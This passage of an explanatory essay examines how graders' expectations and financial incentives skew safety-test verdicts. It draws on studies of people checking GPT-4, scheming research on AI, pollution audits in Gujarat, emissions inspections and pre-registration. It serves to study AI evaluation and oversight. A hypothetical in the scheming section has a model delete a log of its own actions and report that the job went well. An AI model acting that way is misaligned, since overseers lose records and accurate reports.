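Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have known the answers already. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right 75 percent of the time, so anyone who always copied its answers could expect to score 75 percent.

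In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from about 55 percent to 71 percent, but they would have done better by copying the model's answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, to test whether this made them more critical. This group was harder to persuade. They roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, while the others multiplied them by about five. They were also more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. But the two groups' overall improvements in accuracy did not differ significantly. When a model is usually right, people who resist it also lose some correct answers, or at least some justified confidence in them.

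The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For every question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. After some 16 hours of research, the average participant got about 35 questions right, one fewer than if they had simply copied GPT-4's answers. The lists didn't help, and in the first wave of participants they seemed to make the results slightly worse.

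On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Later participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer, showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any detail in the answer as support for the whole answer. In their example, GPT-4 has to choose the better of two Lojban translations of an English sentence, and it explains what parts of each translation mean before it chooses. A reader who looks up three of these explanations and finds them correct may feel she has checked the answer, even though the mistake could be in a fourth.

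Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation for this, but the internet may also be misleading on the questions that misled GPT-4, in which case even an unbiased researcher would drift towards the wrong answer. People moved less towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong, so their research helped somewhat.

One way to separate the two explanations is to have some people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Ten people did this, but the experimenters didn't assign them at random. They scored 73 percent on average, almost the same as the 106 people in the main experiment, but their scores were much more spread out. Two of them, at about 90 and 88 percent, beat everyone in the main experiment, while two others, at 50 and 58 percent, did worse than nearly everyone in it. Seeing the answer may have moved both good and bad researchers closer to GPT-4's own level.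 If so, several people checking the same system would share its mistakes, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. Ten volunteers are too few to establish this, but their results are a good reason to run the experiment with more people, assigned at random.

A grader can be influenced by an answer before seeing it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone who has to judge whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. She already knows what the model will claim, and she may be inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things and her employer hopes the claim is true.

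### Researchers who expect to find a failure

Testers can also expect a model to fail. Someone who has spent years warning that AI models may deceive people might be too quick to read an odd response as deception. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that this has happened in research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They work at the British government's AI Security Institute, so they have no obvious reason to want models to pass.

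They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In the project that gave the paper its title, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Terrace at first thought that Nim was forming sentences, but after studying the video recordings he concluded that Nim was mostly responding to prompts that his teachers had not realised they were giving.

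Summerfield and colleagues find three faults in the ape research that they want researchers who study scheming in AI to avoid. The ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

Suppose a tester asks a model to tidy up a server. The model deletes a log that records what it did, then reports that the job went well. A researcher who expects scheming may see a cover-up, while one who expects a pass may see an ordinary clean-up. The deletion is weak evidence for either reading, because a scheming model and an honest one might both delete the log. The researcher could learn more by giving the model the same task 50 times with a log that contains evidence of a mistake, and 50 times with a harmless log. If the model deletes both equally often, it probably isn't hiding anything.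 If it deletes the first kind 40 times and the second kind 5 times, an ordinary clean-up becomes a much less likely explanation.

False alarms matter even when everyone agrees that missing a dangerous model would be worse. If 5 out of 100 models scheme, a test that flags 95 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest will flag about 33 models, fewer than 5 of which scheme. A company that investigates a few of these alarms and finds nothing may start to ignore them all, including the correct ones.

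There are some good replies to this criticism. A single anecdote can't show how often something happens, but if it holds up, it shows that it can happen, and early research on a new danger often has no more evidence than that. What the model did may also matter more than whether "scheming" is the right word for it. An operator who has lost the log needs to prevent that from happening again, whatever went on inside the model. The comparison with apes is also imperfect, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions, which nobody could do with Nim.

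None of these replies is a reason to avoid control conditions. Summerfield and colleagues criticise how researchers gathered evidence, and a model could be dangerous even if a study of it was poor. Someone who wants a pass can easily misuse their argument by demanding control conditions for every alarming result and for none of the reassuring ones.

### What to hide from the grader

Blinding works against both undue leniency and undue harshness, because a grader who doesn't know which result would be welcome can't easily favour it.

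The people who run a test can hide a lot from its graders. They can remove the maker's name and the version number from a video of a fire test, or from an AI model's answers. They can also withhold whether a sample comes from before or after a repair, how earlier tests went, what other graders thought, and how many more failures would mean an overall fail. A grader judging whether an answer is correct can write down her own answer before she sees the model's. Another engineer can rate each hazard from the technical facts alone. If a second engineer had rated H73 "Unacceptable" without knowing that the ministry's team called it "Tolerable", the disagreement would have been hard to miss.

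Hiding from graders which result their company wants matters most when many results are doubtful. Suppose a model answers 500 dangerous requests and passes if it helps with at most 20 of them (4 percent). It clearly helps with 5, clearly refuses 445 and gives doubtful answers to the other 50. A grader who knows that her company wants a pass counts 10 of the doubtful answers as help, for a total of 15, and the model passes. A blinded grader counts 25 of them as help, for a total of 30, and the model fails. With only 10 doubtful answers, the model would have passed even if the blinded grader had counted all of them as help.

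Blinding can be difficult. The driver in a brake test knows which car he is in, and a grader who reads a lot of AI output may recognise a model by its style. A grader also needs some context. If she doesn't know that the model was working on a company's live server, she may not realise that deleting a file was dangerous. Blinding also can't fix a test that somebody has already made easy. A blinded grader would have passed Celotex's wall, because the thermometers did stay below 600 °C.

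It is harder to say how much blinding would change the verdicts of safety tests. The most direct way to find out is to have blinded and unblinded people grade the same results. Comparing tests that used blinding with tests that didn't is easier but less reliable, because an organisation that blinds its graders is probably careful in other ways too. The effect will also vary from test to test. Knowing what the manager wants might easily sway a grader judging a stopping distance of 70.4 metres, but would hardly affect how she judges one of 95 metres.

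An organisation can measure its own graders with less effort by mixing known failures into the results they grade. If it hides 20 among 500 answers and a grader passes 8 of them, she is missing about 40 percent of failures, at least of that kind. With only 20 planted failures, the true figure could easily be from about 20 to 60 percent, but even that range is useful to someone who had assumed it was close to zero. The planted failures need to look like the doubtful cases that come up in real tests, since anyone can spot an obvious failure.

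## How money and management pressure change verdicts

Probably the best evidence available on how much money changes a test's verdict comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who checked them for pollution. The auditors knew what readings their clients wanted, and often hadn't taken all the measurements they were supposed to report. Hiding known failures among the results, which shows how often a grader misses one, would have been little use here. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator and a group of economists began testing what would happen if the factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

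### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how each plant picked an audit firm and agreed a price with it. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

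The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. A team of auditors could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed a false report. But the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality, and plants, auditors and the regulator all told the economists that the reports were unreliable.

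Low prices may explain this. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. If a plant and its auditor had already agreed on the results, measuring anything was a waste of money. An auditor who insisted on it would have charged more and been less welcome to the plant.

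The economists checked the auditors' readings by sending staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for chimney dust, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors had also reported 73 percent of plants as emitting between three quarters of the limit and the full limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

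The colleges did not find the cluster of readings just under the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if it had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just under the limit was the easiest thing to write without measuring, so some auditors made clean plants look dirtier than they were.

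The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a pass for dust. Out of 100 plants, 41 were within the limit and the auditors passed 93. Even if those 93 included all 41 clean plants, they also included 52 of the 59 dirty ones. In that case, the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 1.1, and a pass should have raised the regulator's confidence that a plant was clean from 41 percent to 44 percent.

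### Changing who chooses and who pays

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the economists assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, and the auditors knew that this might happen but not when. In the second year, the economists began paying for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

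Auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The table covers all eight air and water pollutants that the economists analysed. The figures in its last two rows are correct only if auditors never falsely reported a reading as over the limit. If they sometimes did, the true figures are lower.

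| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was, at best | 66% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass, at best | 1.5 | 7 |

Auditors still filed some false reports under the new system. They put 39 percent of plants in the band just below the dust limit, while the colleges put 14 percent there.

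Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants that paid it directly, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Nor can the firms' having more money explain it, because a richer firm could have afforded to measure properly at every plant.

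Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to tell apart from chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrank the drop to 0.11 standard deviations, although the economists had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

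Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's penalties, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The regulator warned plants of closure or cut off their electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit.

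Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. It is less clear whether they work as well in the long run, because the experiment lasted two years and the people who repeat the measurements could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Which of the changes mattered

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show what any one of them would have done alone. The economists would have needed 16 groups of about 30 plants, one group for each combination, to separate the changes completely. They judged the sample too small even to test each change separately.

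Some of the parts would probably not have worked alone. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, auditors known to be lenient will get more work. If the regulator assigns the auditors but lets the fee fall to 24,000 rupees, the auditors can't afford to take readings. If it raises the fee without checking the work, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect anything like an 80 percent reduction.

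Payment for accuracy started a year later than the other changes, which gives some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to other plants, just as the payments began. Duflo and colleagues think the payments made the reports more accurate. That seems likely, but they didn't assign the payments at random, so something else that changed at the turn of the year could have caused the jump. For example, they had just shown each auditor how his first-year readings would have scored, and some auditors may have realised only then how closely someone was comparing their readings with the colleges'.

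Checks may also improve accuracy even without a bonus, though the evidence is tentative. An audit firm reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently checked one of its clients. The firms had not expected checks at those plants and may have begun to think there could be more.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on cleaning up, and that the cleaner air and water were worth about $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive".

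### Shopping for a lenient inspector

Plant owners in Gujarat could hire a different auditor if they didn't like their audit. Car owners can also switch emissions testers, although each one matters far less to a tester than a factory does to an auditor. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million emissions tests that 11,423 private stations in New York State conducted from 2007 to 2010.

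Because the state fixes the price of a test, stations can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. An owner whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to come back the next year. Most stations also sell repairs, which can be worth far more to them than the test. Outside the New York City area, a test cost $11, while a year of service and repairs for one common model cost more than $2,000.

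About 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so one more nearby rival led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars it would otherwise have failed.

Stations close to rivals might have had honest reasons for passing more cars, such as better mechanics or newer cars in the area. Bennett and colleagues accounted for each car's model, age and mileage, and also made two comparisons that are hard to explain without leniency. One was with stations that test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or university. These stations have no customers to lose, and they didn't pass more cars when other stations were nearby.

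The other comparison relied on a difference between the rules for older and newer cars. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but the computer then reports that some of its self-checks are incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier can pass with two incomplete checks, but newer cars can pass with only one, which makes it much easier to cheat with older cars. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, whereas better mechanics would have raised the rate for both.

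Leniency may be common even though one more rival has only a small effect. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that stations fraudulently pass between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should fail, although these come from an older kind of test that is easier to manipulate. In Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, more than half of the vehicles that a stricter limit put at risk of failing passed as soon as the limit changed. It's unlikely that so many owners had their vehicles repaired just then.

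If leniency is common but one more competitor makes little difference, the first competitor may do most of the damage. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, tested this idea in Chile, where many towns have only one inspection station and the government decides when another may open. They used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new competitor arrived, the overall pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The emissions pass rate rose from 90 percent to about 95, so the stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before.

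The increase was largest where one station had previously been the only one in town. It also began at least six months before the competitor opened, which suggests that stations were building a reputation for easy passes before they had to compete for customers. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had many stations, they found almost no effect. This supports their view that New York's stations already had too many rivals for one more to matter.

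One recommendation is to have a single inspection station serve each area, or to assign each driver to a station and charge for switching. Like random assignment in Gujarat, this stops customers from choosing a tester to get the verdict they want. Drivers might worry about worse service, but the only measure that improved with competition was inspection time, which fell by 26 percent and could reflect either faster service or less careful work.

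### Believing the answer a client wants

An auditor who makes up a dust reading knows he is lying, but some people favour a client without knowingly lying. Much of what happened in Gujarat was fraud, while the next experiments are about motivated reasoning, to use the terms from the earlier example of the tester with the drifting speed sensor.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. In each problem, a company proposed a way of reporting something in its accounts, and it was unclear under the rules whether this was acceptable. The problems were identical except that half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, while the others read that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into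 the company.

Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference is fairly small, and with so few participants, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. But the client was imaginary, nobody would hold the auditors accountable for their answers, and no money was at stake. A real client who pays a large fee every year would probably have more influence.

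Some of the auditors worked out their own answer before judging the company's, but this did not make them detectably more independent. That is slight evidence against having graders write down their own answer before they see someone else's. However, the auditors already knew whom they were working for when they wrote theirs, so hiding the client's identity may be more useful than hiding its answer.

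If people favour a client only for the money, paying them to be accurate should remove the bias. Moore and colleagues tested this with 112 people who were not professional auditors. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side, and everyone received the same information about a company for sale. Each adviser first made a public report of the company's value, which both the buyer and the seller saw, and then gave the experimenters a private estimate, with instructions to be as impartial as possible.

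The private estimate could not help the client. The adviser earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. An adviser who had knowingly exaggerated in public could have dropped the exaggeration in private and collected the bonus.

Even when advisers were paid for accuracy, their private estimates still leaned towards their own side, and Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed what they had said in public. The researchers suggest that someone who has argued for a high price can remember the arguments for it more easily than the arguments against it. They also suggest that changing her mind would mean admitting she had said something she didn't believe.

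Three dollars isn't much, and a larger bonus might have made people think harder. But a bonus can only correct a bias that people can notice in themselves. This may explain why payment for accuracy seemed to work in Gujarat. An auditor there could earn the higher fee simply by taking the measurement and writing down the result. An adviser who sincerely thinks a company is worth $18 million doesn't know whether to raise or lower that estimate.

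The timing also differed. Moore's advisers took a side and then had to be impartial. In Gujarat, the economists had already been choosing and paying the auditors for a year when they started paying for accuracy, so the auditors no longer had a client to please. Removing a tester's stake in the result before she starts work is therefore probably safer than rewarding her for ignoring it. This matters most for verdicts that depend on judgement, such as whether an AI model's odd answer counts as dangerous, and less for readings that someone else can repeat.

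### Regulators' work done by the maker's employees

Employees can face more pressure to pass a product than outside auditors, who can at least look for another client. An employee who refuses to give a manager the pass they want may have to find another job. Financial pressure reaches employees through salaries, promotions and deadlines.

Even in New York, leniency seems to come from organisations more than from corrupt individuals. Bennett and colleagues note that inspectors earn an hourly wage and that undercover investigators rarely found them taking bribes. When an inspector changes jobs, his pass rate moves towards that of the new station. He sees what his colleagues do and what brings customers back, even if no one orders him to pass a car.

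Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the model to Boeing. Some of Boeing's own engineers checked, on the FAA's behalf, that parts of the design met the rules, while Boeing continued to pay them and make decisions about their careers.

Delegation makes sense because a regulator can't employ enough specialists to check every part of every new aircraft, and the engineers who know a design best usually work for the company that made it. But a delegated engineer who finds a problem has to tell her own employer that the aircraft isn't ready, possibly after the employer has promised airlines a delivery date. The effect of deadlines on bias varied a lot in experiments with software testers, but the participants' jobs weren't at risk.

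The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. The report criticised the conflict of interest in having Boeing employees act for the FAA, and the undue pressure on those employees. It cited a staff survey in which some of them said they had felt such pressure.

A survey like this shows that the pressure was real, but not how many wrong approvals resulted. An engineer can feel pressure and still refuse to sign, and others may give way without noticing any. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, the most compromised engineers could be among those who report no pressure. Complaints might then fall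 because managers have stopped pressuring their staff or because the staff have stopped resisting.

The whole Gujarat package would be hard to apply to delegated engineers. The FAA could choose which engineer approves which part of a design, but that engineer would still work for Boeing the next year. Repeating a random sample of the work would be easier. If FAA engineers redid one delegated approval in 20 from the original data, without seeing the first verdict, they could compare the two and estimate how often the company's engineers were too lenient. Nobody knows whether this would work as well as it did with pollution readings, since two honest engineers may disagree about a design more often than two honest laboratories do about a water sample.

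### Reasons to fail a product

The incentives described so far all favour a pass, but others favour strictness. A company that sells a dangerous product may have to pay damages, recall it and explain itself in court. Testers may lose their licence or reputation, and many take pride in being strict.

Liability can strongly discourage a maker from taking risks its managers recognize, but it doesn't stop them from convincing themselves that a risk is small. Suppose a delay to fix the brakes of a new car would cost $10 million, and a serious defect would eventually cost $300 million in claims and recalls. If there is a 5 percent chance of such a defect, launching now costs $15 million on average, and even a manager who cares only about money should wait. If the chance is 2 percent, the average cost is $6 million, and he should launch. The decision therefore depends on whether he estimates the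 chance at 2 percent or 5 from the test results, and motivated reasoning affects uncertain judgements like this.

It also works only if the victims can identify who harmed them. Nobody who breathes dirty air can sue the station that passed a particular car. A driver with faulty brakes is in danger himself, so he has a reason to want an honest inspection. Yet in Chile, the pass rate for safety checks rose by about 5 percentage points when a competitor arrived, as it did for emissions checks. Barahona and colleagues found no effect on accidents. One explanation they offer is that drivers learned about the faults anyway and either had them repaired later or drove more carefully.

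Auditors can profit from a reputation for strictness if someone is willing to pay for it. Some evidence suggests that even in Gujarat, audit firms with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But Duflo and colleagues point to recent American experience, in which a few large firms with famous names dominated a market and still didn't report reliably without supervision. The threat of losing a licence can also be weak. In 2010, New York's inspectors made nearly 7,000 open and undercover visits to emissions stations. Those visits, together with customer complaints, led to 66 revoked licences and 109 suspensions, affecting roughly 2 percent of stations.

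The accountants in Moore's first experiment had unusually good reasons to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a court convicted it of obstructing justice, and several worried that this would reflect badly on them. The consent form they had just signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Their professional caution made them stricter, and they rejected about three quarters of the accounts they saw, but they still approved more when the company was their client.

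A company's own testers may also report an unwelcome result and be listened to. Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model next month, but its internal tests show that the model doesn't reliably stay within what it is authorised to do. If the developer shelves the release despite strong commercial reasons to want a pass, that would disprove the claim that developers' own tests always end in a pass.

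A cancelled release would be only weak evidence of how often developers stop unsafe models. Suppose developers build 20 unsafe models. If testers stop nine out of ten on average, the public will almost certainly hear of a cancelled release. But if they stop only one in ten, there is still an 88 percent chance that they stop at least one of the 20. About 18 unsafe models would then pass, and the public wouldn't hear about those unless something went wrong.

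People investigated the 737 MAX and Celotex's fire test because of disasters, so we can learn little from these cases about how often pressure leads to a false pass in ordinary work. The economists in Gujarat could measure the rate because they remeasured plants whether or not anyone suspected them. To do the same for AI developers, somebody outside the companies would have to retest a random sample of the models that had passed, and would also need to know about the models the companies had quietly held back.

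## Fixing the pass criteria before the test

Retesting systems that passed can show how often testers were too lenient, but only after they have given their verdicts. Many of the false passes described so far happened because someone made a choice after seeing a result, such as blaming the sensor or rerunning the test. Pre-registration means recording and dating the test plan and pass criteria before anyone sees a result. People can still make such choices later, but readers can detect them by comparing the plan with the report.

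### One short plan

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its new brakes rarely fail on wet roads. A complete plan could be as short as this.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | On wet roads in this country, the brakes fail in fewer than 1 in 100 emergency stops from 80 km/h |
| Quantity measured | Distance from the first touch of the pedal to standstill. A stop longer than 60 metres is a failure. A technician calibrates the sensor every morning |
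| Threshold and reason | No failures. With 300 stops, this puts the upper 95 percent limit just below 1 percent, the failure rate of the model now on sale |
| Number of trials | 300 valid stops, one on each of 300 stretches of wet road that a computer picks at random |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends after 300 valid stops, whatever the results. Nobody may repeat the series with the same brakes |
| Exclusions | A stop is invalid if the starting speed was below 79 or above 81 km/h, or if the sensor lost its signal. The driver repeats it on the same stretch, and the report lists it |
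| Who decides | A technician who can't see the distances rules on exclusions. The test house gives the verdict, and the maker may only comment |
| What a fail triggers | The maker doesn't sell the car until it has changed the brakes and the new design has passed under a new plan |

Several entries rule out excuses that came up earlier. If the technician calibrates the sensor every morning, nobody can recalibrate it only after a bad stop, and she can't exclude a stop for being too long if she can't see the stopping distances.

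The reason for the threshold matters because a number without one is easy to change later. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) bases the standard of evidence on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe AI model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and she starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. She then needs a result with a likelihood ratio of 100. To distinguish a model that does harm in 1 percent of trials from one that does harm in 0.5 percent, she needs 915 trials without harm. If both rates are ten times lower, she needs 9,204.

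The testers also have to define what counts as one trial. Ten stops on the same road are partly repeats of each other, which is why the plan uses 300 different stretches. With ten stops on each of 30 roads and a correlation of 0.1 between stops on the same road, the 300 stops would provide about as much information as 158 independent stops. For AI models, Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred requests, each based on the last answer, has run one trial.

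Her example of an unclear unit is Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. The testers sampled five answers to each of 328 requests, or 1,640 answers in all, and counted 4 harmful cases among the 328 requests. They didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so a reader can't work out how often a user would get a harmful answer.

### What one excluded run can do

If the brakes never fail in 300 stops, the upper limit for the failure rate is 0.99 percent, using the exact formula behind the rule of three. One failure raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the brakes fail the test. If the testers then decide that the driver was tired and drop that stop, they have 299 stops with no failures and a limit of 0.997 percent, so the brakes pass.

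Brakes with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 stops would pass the planned test about 5 percent of the time. If the testers can always find a reason to drop one failure, the same brakes would pass about 20 percent of the time.

The strict rule also rejects some good brakes. A design that fails only once in 1,000 stops would still have at least one failure in 300 stops about 26 percent of the time, so testers will sometimes be right to think a failure was bad luck. They can allow for this in advance by planning 473 stops and permitting one failure. This plan takes 173 more stops, but it supports the same claim, that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and wrongly fails the good design only about 8 percent of the time.

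They can allow for a second attempt in the same way. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for checking the work of AI research agents in which every audit started uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if it is never finished. For the brakes, a maker who wants two attempts could split the 5 percent allowance equally between them. Each attempt would then need 368 clean stops instead of 299. Unfinished attempts count because a tester could otherwise abandon any series that started badly.

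### What happened when heart trials had to register

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. Most people involved in a drug trial hope to find that the drug works, much as those involved in a safety test hope for a pass. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the American government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered the main measure before publication in all of the later trials and in none of the earlier ones.

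Researchers who haven't named a main measure in advance can collect many and report the one with the best result. A useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one measure, but a 28 percent chance of doing so on at least one of 13 independent measures. In 12 of the 25 registered trials that Kaplan and Irvin examined, there was a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one, so the researchers in almost half the trials might have claimed success if they had been free to choose their measure afterward.

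Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations for the drop fairly convincingly. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since about 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo. Drug companies still supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But around 2000, ordinary heart care had also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become directly involved in running most trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop.

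According to the study's list of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones received their first funding before 2000. They registered before publishing, but some may have already begun collecting data. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57 to 8 percent, but the study can't show how much.

### Registered and then ignored

A registered plan does little if nobody compares it with the report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the two for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five had endorsed a standard that requires researchers to report every planned measure and declare any changes.

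In 58 of the trials (87 percent), researchers departed from the plan without disclosing it. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because the average trial had 12 secondary measures and leaving out one was enough to count. But in 13 trials, researchers left out a primary measure altogether. Across all the trials, they correctly reported 76 percent of their primary measures and 55 percent of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new measures without declaring them.

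Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether each switch made a treatment look better. They cite a review of earlier studies, and in the ones that did examine this, the switches favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

The journals received a correction letter for each of the 58 trials and published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter. One of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said it used its own judgement about which measures to report. The *Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

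Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, far less than running one. A safety regulator could do the same check and would have more power than a letter writer, because it can refuse to approve a product until the report matches the plan. A plan as short as the one for the brakes would help, because a plan with 13 measures is harder to keep track of.

### A protocol for AI tests

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) adapts pre-registration to AI evaluation in a six-phase protocol. Evaluators decide what the test is for, choose their methods and analysis, and write a project plan. Before collecting data, they submit the plan to a repository that records the date. They then collect the data, analyse it, draw conclusions and write a report that explains every departure from the plan. They can revise earlier steps if they document the changes. They can make the plan public or show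 it only to a trusted outsider.

A dated plan doesn't rule out that the evaluators ran the test before writing it. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that evaluators can't make once they have finished the test. The protocol also has a gap for safety tests. Evaluators set their criteria for success at the start, but they decide on next steps, including whether to release the system, only in the last phase. By then they know the result, and everyone knows the consequences of a fail. Carro and colleagues say they don't cover in detail how to turn results into a release decision, so a safety tester who uses the protocol should add that part to the plan herself.

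They also warn that it suits some work badly, such as tests on very short deadlines. This is a problem for AI testing, because some outside testers reportedly get only days with a model. Testers in a hurry may need a plan most, and they could still write a one-page plan in that time.

There is little evidence yet on how well the protocol works. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six examples, but five apply it to studies that other researchers had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical.

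### Proving when a criterion existed

Testers can prove that a plan existed by a certain date without asking anyone to trust them. They put the plan in a file and run it through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. An independent service then signs the string together with the time. If the testers later produce the file, anyone can recalculate the string and check that it matches the signed one.

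*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test that used hashes this way. Before collecting results, the researchers locked their predictions, the pass and fail criteria, the exact instructions to the models, and the scripts that would judge the answers. If they later found a real flaw, they created a new version with its own hash and left the old one in place.

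The testers can publish the string and keep the plan secret until the test is over. This partly addresses the concern, raised in the online note *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, that a public register could draw attention to dangerous research.

A small Estonian company, Falsify, has built a tool called PRML that does all this for AI tests. In an appeal for money on the funding site Manifund, its developer says the tool proves that the criterion came first, but not that the result is correct. He adds that it can't yet tie the criterion to the particular run that the testers report.

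A hash also can't show what else the testers did. A company could run the test in private, see a failure rate of 1.8 percent, register a limit of 2 percent, and run the test again. Or it could register five plans, with limits from 0.5 to 3 percent, and reveal only one that its product met. A public register that lists every commitment under the company's name would expose the five plans. The private run is harder to detect, unless an outside tester holds the test materials.

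Hardly anyone uses such tools. In August 2026, the developer of PRML wrote that adoption was close to zero and that no customer had yet paid for a trial. He had also read 29 published case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in only 3. He stands to gain from finding such gaps, though he published his notes on each document.

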